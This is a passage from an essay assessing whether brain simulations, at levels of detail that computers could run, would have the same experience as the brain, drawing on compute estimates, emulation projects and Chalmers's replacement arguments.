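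The wiring diagram may also be more useful than Randi's results first suggest. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and Jonathan Pillow built a model that allowed direct links only between neurons that share a synapse, but fitted the strength of each link to recordings. The model predicted much of the worm's response to stimulation, because signals can reach a neuron through several others.

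Modellers have already simulated a diffusing chemical's effect on mammalian neurons without tracking its molecules. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes a detailed model of mouse cortex with over 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses. The modellers represented noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) by changing the conductance of one kind of ion channel in one type of neuron. The model accurately predicted how firing changes when experimenters block noradrenaline receptors.

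Most models don't include even that much. In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues say that models still largely omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical adjustment of neural activity. They say it is unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. Their list of factors that could prove necessary is similar to McLean's and includes glia, hormones, ion concentrations and the diffusion of signalling molecules. They think only modelling and experiment can settle the question. They propose to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then find out which of the data a faithful model needs.

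Zanichelli and colleagues leave out consciousness, so even a complete success by their standard would not settle whether the encoding condition in McLean's argument is met. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly. It thought a human emulation was probably a few decades away.

### What each level of detail costs

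Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much computing power would be enough to perform the tasks a human brain can. He focused on signals between cells because what happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to others. A model that gets those signals right can leave out or summarize the rest. He wrote this four years before McLean's post, but it is a good reply to the regress, since it lets a modeller stop adding mechanisms inside a cell once the cell's outputs are right.

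Part of his estimate covers firing decisions, the calculation of when each neuron spikes. The table compares his figures for 10¹¹ neurons with the speed of El Capitan, an American supercomputer that reached about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in the November 2025 ranking of the world's fastest machines.

| Model of each neuron | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for the whole brain | Share of El Capitan |
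|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10¹³ | 0.0006% |
| Izhikevich neuron, a simple spiking model | 13 | 10¹⁵ | 0.06% |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with one compartment | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ | 6% |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev's team | 10 million | 10²¹ | 560 machines |
| The detailed neuron that the network copies | 10 billion (very rough) | 10²⁴ | 560,000 machines |

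Carlsmith assumes the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and argues that its energy supply limits the average synapse to between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second. At 1 to 100 operations per spike, simulating the synapses would add 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Several of the learning rules he considers would only about double the computation needed for a network with fixed connections.

He thinks task performance requires less detail than Hodgkin-Huxley models include, partly because simpler models predict spikes fairly well. In one study he cites, a model with two equations predicted 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. For real pyramidal neurons in a dish, simple models have predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes. Not all spikes are predictable, because a neuron doesn't respond to the same input in exactly the same way every time.

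Carlsmith also argues that neurons sometimes use complicated biophysics to perform a simple operation. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use the biophysics of its dendrites and cell body to take logarithms, add and multiply, which a program can do directly. Artificial networks perform very hard tasks with crude units, and the choice of function for those units often makes little difference. His impression was that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view on the question, perhaps most, would agree with him about Hodgkin-Huxley detail.

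The spike predictions are weaker evidence than they seem from the percentages. Experimenters usually inject current into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, the part Beniaguev's team found hard to model. A model could also get most spikes right but miss the ones that matter. Carlsmith gives the analogy of someone who can predict the volume of a conversation and when the speakers take turns, but can't produce a meaningful sentence.

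Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. He argues that other chemical processes shouldn't change these estimates much, because many of them are slow. Even a generous allowance for them may be manageable. He cites an estimate of a million chemical computations per second in each neuron. If each computation takes one operation, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁷ operations per second, the same as for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

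All these figures are for matching the brain's inputs and outputs, and Carlsmith excludes phenomenal consciousness from his definition of a task. Hatfield-Dodds can use these figures to support his claim that a simulated person could behave normally. His further claim, that this would be enough for consciousness, needs a separate argument.

### What happens on real machines

Counting operations makes simulation look easier than it is. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits on simulating brains the size of a mammal's are now memory and the speed of communication between processors. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the simple spiking model in the table, ran a large brain simulation without enough memory to store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

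In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), Wenlian Lu and colleagues ran 86 billion simple spiking neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds. This is too slow to meet McLean's definition, but the simulation is much closer to running in real time than to needing the astronomical computing resources he describes.

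More detailed neurons are much further from real time. In 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute's Anton Arkhipov ran about 9 million many-compartment neurons, as many as in a mouse's whole cortex, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each second of activity took up to 32 seconds. Fugaku performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and a human brain has about 9,500 times as many neurons as the model. In proportion, a human brain at this level of detail would need

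4 × 10¹⁷ × 32 × 9,500 ≈ 10²³

operations per second to run in real time. Programs rarely use a machine's full speed, so the true number of operations is probably lower. Still, it is a useful check on the last row of the table, which Carlsmith marks with a question mark.

Modellers of small brains have been held back by a lack of data rather than computing power. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the behaviour of the worm's nervous system, although it has only 302 neurons, which any computer can easily handle. McLean could fairly reply that this is another form of his problem, because someone who doesn't know which mechanisms matter can't write a program that includes them, however little computing power it would need. But that is a reason to doubt that anyone will write the program soon, not that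 a computer on Earth could run it.

### One chemical calculated two ways

A rough calculation for adenosine shows how much the cost depends on the level of detail. Suppose a modeller divides a brain of 1.2 litres into cubes with sides of 1 millimetre, and gives each cube a single adenosine concentration, a. It changes according to

da/dt = r − a/τ + (D/L²) × Σ(aₙ − a)

where r is the rate at which cells release adenosine, τ is how long it lasts before cells remove it, D is how fast it diffuses, L is the side of the cube, and the sum runs over the six neighbouring cubes, each with concentration aₙ. An update takes about 20 operations. With 1.2 million cubes and 10 updates per second, the cost is

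1.2 × 10⁶ × 20 × 10 = 2.4 × 10⁸

operations per second, which a phone could manage.

Now suppose the modeller follows every molecule. About a fifth of the brain's volume is fluid between the cells, and at a typical concentration of 100 nanomoles per litre this fluid contains about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ molecules of adenosine. To tell whether a molecule meets a receptor, the program should move it no more than about 10 nanometres at a time, which takes some 20 million steps per second. With 10 operations per step, the cost is

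1.4 × 10¹⁶ × 2 × 10⁷ × 10 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

operations per second. That is about 10¹⁶ times as much as the first version, and more than a million El Capitans, for a single chemical.

The coarse version would fail if adenosine levels varied within a cube in a way that affected the mind. This is quite possible, since astrocytes produce adenosine near particular synapses. The modeller could then use cubes 10 micrometres wide. There would be a million times as many cubes, and because molecules cross a smaller cube faster, the program would have to update them perhaps 100 times per second. It would then need 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, still only about 0.1% of El Capitan's speed.

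Below that size, much of the variation is random. A cube 10 micrometres wide holds about 12,000 molecules of adenosine, and the number varies by chance by about 1%. A cube 1 micrometre wide, roughly the surroundings of one synapse, holds about 12, and the number varies by almost 30%. But a molecule diffuses out of the smaller cube in about a millisecond. Unless something keeps replenishing the pattern, a model should work as well with a random number as with the molecules' actual positions.

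McLean's regress adds other mechanisms that affect adenosine, such as temperature and blood flow. Suppose each 10-micrometre cube has 100 such quantities and each directly affects every other, giving 9,900 interactions. At two operations per interaction and 100 updates per second, the total is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, slightly more than El Capitan can do. So a modeller can add many interacting mechanisms, and the computation required is large but not absurd. Following each molecule of just one of them takes about a million times more computation. The regress therefore makes a simulation impractical only if the mechanisms have to be modelled at much smaller scales, and McLean's reply to Hatfield-Dodds doesn't show that they do.

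### How much computing McLean allows

McLean puts the theoretical maximum for a classical computer on Earth at about 2¹⁰⁰ operations per second, or 1.3 × 10³⁰. The post originally gave 2³⁵, but McLean corrected it after commenter Drake Thomas pointed out that a single H100, an AI chip, already reaches about 2⁴⁵. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, questioned a figure of 10²⁰ parameters for a network that tracks only spikes, because the brain has 200 to 300 trillion synapses and each would need hundreds of thousands of parameters. The post now gives 10¹⁵, or about three to five per synapse.

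McLean compares this maximum with an exact quantum simulation of all the brain's atoms, which he says would take at least 2^(10²⁶) operations per second. He concludes that the program of the mind must be 2^(10²⁴) times simpler. He seems to have divided the exponents instead of subtracting them. Subtracting gives 2^(10²⁶ − 100). The error doesn't affect his argument, because both numbers are enormous.

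The comparison is misleading, though, because there are many levels of detail between spikes and an exact quantum simulation. Carlsmith collects rough estimates for some of them. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put a simulation of the brain's metabolism at 10²⁵ operations per second, and a simulation of its protein complexes at 10²⁷. Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate the brain in detail, estimated about 4 × 10²⁹ for a molecular simulation in real time. All three are below McLean's limit of 1.3 × 10³⁰. Only Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules, 10⁴³, is far above it.

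So by McLean's own definition, a program could include the brain's metabolism and its protein complexes and still count as simple enough. He could reasonably answer that nobody is likely to build a machine anywhere near that limit, which is about 700 billion times El Capitan's speed. A machine like El Capitan could probably run Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with a few chemical levels for each small region, but the many-compartment neurons that Beniaguev's team copied would need a machine about half a million times faster.

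## Whether leaving a mechanism out would change experience or end it

A model that a large machine can run, with spiking neurons and a few chemical levels for each small region, might omit a mechanism that matters. The result could be a simulated person whose experience differs slightly from the original's, or a machine that feels nothing. McLean's argument supports the first outcome much better than the second.

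### Three conclusions of different strength

Someone who says that a simple model would miss the brain's experience could mean any of these:

1. The model would not have exactly the same experience as the brain.
2. It would not even have a similar experience.
3. It would have no experience.

Each claim implies the ones above it but not the ones below. Most of the evidence about particular mechanisms bears only on whether the experience would be exactly the same. If a model left out adenosine, for example, the simulated person might never feel sleepy after a long day. That would change the person's experience, but caffeine blocks adenosine's receptors, and nobody thinks that coffee drinkers stop having experiences.

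This distinction underlies JBlack's objection that McLean had argued only against a perfect replica of one particular brain. McLean replied that he meant the same experience, which fits the question in his post's title of whether the mind is a program, not whether a program could approximate it.

That answers JBlack, but it may leave McLean arguing against a view that few people hold. Byrnes called the post "massive overkill" because he thought the strict claim obviously false. He took computational functionalists to mean the same kind of experience, as in his thermostat example. He expected them to say that if he ran his brain's algorithm on five computers with different random numbers, all five would be conscious and have an equal claim to be him, even if their memories and goals drifted apart.

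Another commenter objected that the thermostat example feels convincing only because Byrnes keeps the same body throughout, whereas a simulation would not keep it. This is a reasonable doubt about whether the simulation would be the same person, but it has less bearing on what the simulation would feel.

Harth defended McLean. He thought that the word "functionalist" covers two groups with incompatible beliefs, and that McLean was addressing those who regard conscious experience as something real and definite. He said that many of them do hold the view McLean attacked. Harth also thought one could ask how similar two experiences are without asking whether they belong to the same person. He thought noise didn't matter, because a simulation could have similar noise of its own.

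But a simulation with its own noise would soon have different thoughts from the brain it copied. Harth therefore defends McLean by moving to the claim about similar experience. McLean would then have to show that omitting a mechanism makes a large difference, not just some difference. Herd accused McLean of conflating the two standards and said that "close is close enough for me". In *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean accepts that his arguments have much less force against claims about a similar experience, or any experience at all.

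### From a different experience to an incomplete program

McLean cares about exact sameness because he takes computational functionalism to imply that the right program specifies every aspect of an experience. He argues that if a simulation's experience differs from the brain's, the program at most partly specifies that experience, which must also depend on something else, such as the hardware.

Whether this follows depends on which program he means. Suppose the brain runs a program P that includes adenosine, and a modeller writes a simpler program Q that leaves it out. If Q produces a different experience, then Q does not specify the brain's experience, but P still might.

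McLean's conclusion would follow if two systems ran exactly the same program but had different experiences, because something other than the program would have to explain the difference. A brain and a model that omits one of its mechanisms aren't such a case, because they don't run the same program.

McLean could answer that P is too large for any computer on Earth. That would count against practical computational functionalism, but not against the general view that experience is the execution of some program. He argues separately against the general view, on the grounds that computation belongs to our descriptions of a system while experience belongs to the system itself. That argument would apply equally to a simulation that left nothing out.

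McLean's discussion of octopuses shows why it matters whether two experiences must feel the same or only be of the same broad type. An octopus has a doughnut-shaped brain and most of its neurons are in its arms, but it avoids harmful things and learns to stay away from places where it was hurt. Putnam took this as evidence that very different nervous systems can produce pain. McLean accepts that octopus pain and human pain may be of the same broad type, but says we can't assume they feel the same unless we already accept functionalism. He is right, but if octopuses feel pain at all, an experience of the same broad type doesn't require a close copy of human neural organization. A simulated human brain with some of its chemistry missing could be organized much more like a human brain than an octopus's brain is, although it would not be alive.

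McLean goes too far when he writes, about mind uploading, that coarse simulations of people's brains "will not be conscious" if computational functionalism is wrong. Yet in the same post he warns that this would not rule out conscious AI, because computers might be conscious for some other reason. Simulated brains might also be conscious for some other reason.

### Chalmers's replacement argument

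A commenter on that post asked McLean to distinguish a copy of a person that doesn't behave like the original from one that behaves correctly but has no experience, or an alien one. If leaving out a mechanism disrupted the model's signalling as an anaesthetic disrupts the brain's, the simulated person would stop talking, and the modeller would know something was wrong. It is much harder to say whether a mechanism could matter to experience without affecting signalling or behaviour.

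In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that two systems with the same functional organization, and in corresponding states, very probably have exactly the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Two systems have the same functional organization, in his sense, if they have corresponding parts with corresponding states, and those states depend on one another and on outside inputs in the same way. The organization must be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do.

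He relies mainly on the thought experiment that Godfrey-Smith criticized, in which silicon parts replace neurons one by one. If the final all-silicon system feels nothing, experience must either stop suddenly at some point in the series or fade away.

If experience stops suddenly as neurons are gradually replaced, then replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could end a whole field of experience. Chalmers says no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.

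If experience fades as silicon parts replace neurons, someone halfway through the replacement would be like Joe. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise of the crowd, because his parts work just as the original neurons did. But he sees only tepid pink and murky brown, and hears only a distant rumble. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that experience would not fade and that the silicon system would be conscious.

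The philosopher John Searle had imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realizes with horror that he is going blind while his voice calmly reports a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain could not produce this realization, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

A further argument concerns the kind of experience. Suppose the silicon system sees blue where the original brain sees red. If surgeons replaced the brain a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to change the experience noticeably, since ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue. Suppose they install the silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Each flip would change the colour the person experiences while staring at an apple, but the person would notice nothing,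 because both circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain.

In an argument that bears directly on McLean's list, Chalmers points out that molecules in the brain constantly change while neurons keep doing the same work. If such details affected experience independently of that work, our experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing.

Chalmers usually speaks of neurons, but he says that if glia have more than a trivial role, they are also parts of the organization and the surgeons must replace them too. The same would apply to the ATP that cells release as a signal. If the replacement argument works, no mechanism can matter to experience without affecting what the system does or would do. The argument therefore favours Herd's approach of judging a mechanism by its effect on signalling, but it leaves open whether spikes are enough and how many mechanisms a model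 needs.

### Objections to the replacement argument

McLean takes one objection from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says the argument has an "audience problem". In McLean's retelling, Chalmers asks the patient after each operation whether they are still conscious, and the patient always says yes. But people who doubt that a silicon brain is conscious have no reason to trust that answer from a patient whose brain is half or wholly silicon.

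That is a good objection to McLean's version of the story. Chalmers grants that Joe would say the same things whatever he felt, so his argument relies on a different premise, that a rational conscious being could not be so wrong about its own experience. A sceptic can question that premise too, because all the evidence for it comes from beings with ordinary brains.

In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees with Chalmers about the switch between red and blue, finding it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real change in such a case. A commenter sided with Chalmers, and pointed out that Chalmers never called an unnoticed change a contradiction, only extremely odd.

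McLean also doubts that anyone could make the chips. A chip would need to detect every kind of neurotransmitter at every point on its surface, work out the effects fast enough to keep up with its neighbours, and make new neurotransmitter from recycled chemicals. The designer might discover that only a neuron can do everything a neuron does. Cao and Godfrey-Smith have similar doubts.

Chalmers anticipated this. If silicon cannot do a neuron's job, no silicon system has the brain's organization, so his principle does not apply to silicon systems. That protects the principle but makes it less useful to Herd. Before Herd can apply it to a simple model, he has to show that the model shares the brain's organization in enough detail, which McLean disputes.

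A commenter on McLean's later post offered another argument for the same conclusion. People's experiences must affect what they say about them, because otherwise the two would keep matching by coincidence. Everything people say results from neurons firing. The commenter concluded that experience must lie in the pattern of firing, so anything that preserves the pattern also preserves the experience.

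In the same discussion, someone quoted a reply from the philosopher Ned Block, who compares two machines that perform the same computation, one with electricity and the other with fluid in pipes. The fluid plays a causal role in the hydraulic machine, but we can't infer from this that the electronic machine contains fluid. Experience might likewise play a causal role in a living brain and be absent from a silicon one, where something else plays that role. This answers the point about coincidence, but gives no reason to think that experience is like the fluid rather than the computation, which both machines share.

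Mogensen (2025) focuses on the case of Joe in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* because Chalmers now considers fading the stronger of his two arguments. Mogensen compares Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle. Admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold, keeping the statue's shape. At some stage it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

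Suppose that Joe's vivid experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity in brain tissue. As chips replace his neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether Joe still has the vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a faded one. So he is not a conscious person who is wrong about his experience, and no single neuron's replacement definitely ends the experience.

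This solution needs two assumptions. One is that consciousness has borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers doubt. The other is a form of holism, the view that the parts of an overall experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If holism is false, replacing only the neurons that handle vision might leave Joe hearing and smelling normally but seeing nothing, while he insisted that he could see. Chalmers's objection would then apply again.

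In an earlier version, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Mogensen was confident about borderline cases but wavered on whether he believed the holism. He claimed to have exposed weaknesses in Chalmers's argument, not to have refuted it.

His reply makes it coherent to say that biological material matters even where it changes no signal. But the reply doesn't help McLean much. If experience is activity in brain tissue, a computer simulation of every molecule still contains no brain tissue, so adding mechanisms to the model would not produce experience. The number of mechanisms and the computing power needed to simulate them would be irrelevant, as they are in McFadden's theory.

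### The missing premise

McLean would need a further premise to get from "this mechanism affects neurons" to "experience needs this mechanism". Schwitzgebel describes two forms this premise could take in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*

The premise might be that consciousness requires some broad ability or form of organization that biology makes possible and computers can't achieve. Its defenders would have to show both that consciousness needs this ability and that computers could not realistically have it. For example, if frogs are conscious, defenders would have to argue that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's behaviour and general mental organization. In discussing ATP, McLean describes effects on firing but identifies no such ability.

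Alternatively, a computer might match all the broad abilities of a frog or a person and still lack a low-level process that consciousness requires. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but thinks anyone who defends the idea must explain why that process matters. They would have to accept that two beings could learn, talk, plan and cooperate equally well although only one felt anything. He also argues that sophisticated aliens made of many different materials have probably evolved, and that it would be strange if only those with our chemistry were conscious. This argument is weaker against a broad requirement such as metabolism, which all evolved aliens might meet in some form.

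McLean recognizes that a premise is missing. In a footnote to his later post, he says that anyone who denies that silicon chips could be conscious must state and defend a "crucial thesis" that links consciousness to biology tightly enough to exclude the chips.

Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, proposes as a crux the claim that, given the laws of nature, nothing can have an experience without having a biological state. He calls this the biological requirement. He wants people to be able to ask whether any piece of evidence makes the claim more or less likely, and he does not argue that it is true. The requirement doesn't imply that experiences are biological states, since it would also hold if experience depended on functional organization that only living tissue could support.

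For a single mechanism, the matching premise would be that nothing can have an experience unless that mechanism operates in it. McLean could then conclude that a model without the mechanism would feel nothing, even if he hadn't shown that the mechanism affects firing. Without this premise, an effect on firing suggests at most that the model's experience would be different, unless the omission stopped the model from working.

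Evidence from human brains can't easily establish the premise. Saad points out that even if an experience always accompanied a certain neural state in people, it would also accompany whatever function that state performs. The human evidence would not show which mattered. The same problem arises for ATP, because ATP and the work it does occur together in every human brain.

*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports a similar criticism of Seth. Leonard Dung splits Seth's case into two premises, that only living systems have some feature and that consciousness requires it, and finds little support for the second. Matthias Michel adds that bodies also regulate themselves in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, so self-regulation does not distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. This leaves the second premise unsupported but doesn't refute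 it, because something consciousness requires can also be present in unconscious states.

McLean does not need the strong premise if he sticks to his stated target. He needs only the weaker claim that some differences in the mechanism change what an experience is like, in ways that no practical model can capture. His example of sleep pressure supports the idea that such differences change experience, but not the idea that no practical model can capture the changes.

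Herd would reject both versions. He needs something like a premise that Saad quotes from Nick Bostrom, that neurotransmitters and other chemicals affect experience "only via their direct or indirect influence on computational activities". Chalmers's argument supports this premise but doesn't prove it. The premise also doesn't imply that the computational activities are simple, so Herd has to establish that separately, from evidence about what the mechanisms do.

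### Why behaviour cannot decide it

Behaviour is good evidence about whether some mechanisms affect experience. If a drug that blocks adenosine makes people say they feel less sleepy, we can reasonably conclude that adenosine affects how they feel. If a simulated person never tires, the model has probably left something out.

But behaviour can't show whether a mechanism matters beyond its effects on signalling. Chalmers suggests that, in principle, someone could have the switch installed in their own brain and report what happened. By design, the two circuits have the same effects on speech, so the person would report no change whether or not their experience of the apple had changed from red to blue.

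Functionalists also disagree among themselves about such cases. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, discusses Blockhead, a thought experiment in which a computer replaces a person's brain and controls the body by radio. The computer looks up each pattern of sensory signals in a spreadsheet, sends the muscles the commands listed beside it, and opens the next sheet. With enough sheets, the body would behave exactly as before. Most functionalists would deny or doubt that this system had a mind, because its inner workings are so unlike a brain's. But Pelczar argues that any system with the same inputs and outputs as a brain would have the same mental properties.

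If most functionalists are right about Blockhead, McLean can argue that experience depends on how a neuron produces its output, without claiming that it requires brain tissue. Experience might depend on the chemical steps inside the neuron, even when a much simpler calculation would produce the same spikes. A detailed simulation could then have experiences that a simple one lacked, and the computation needed to include every mechanism would matter after all. Carlsmith's method of summarizing whatever happens inside a cell would preserve the behaviour but might lose the experience. McLean would still need a reason to think that experience depends on those chemical steps, and comparing the two simulations' behaviour could not provide one.
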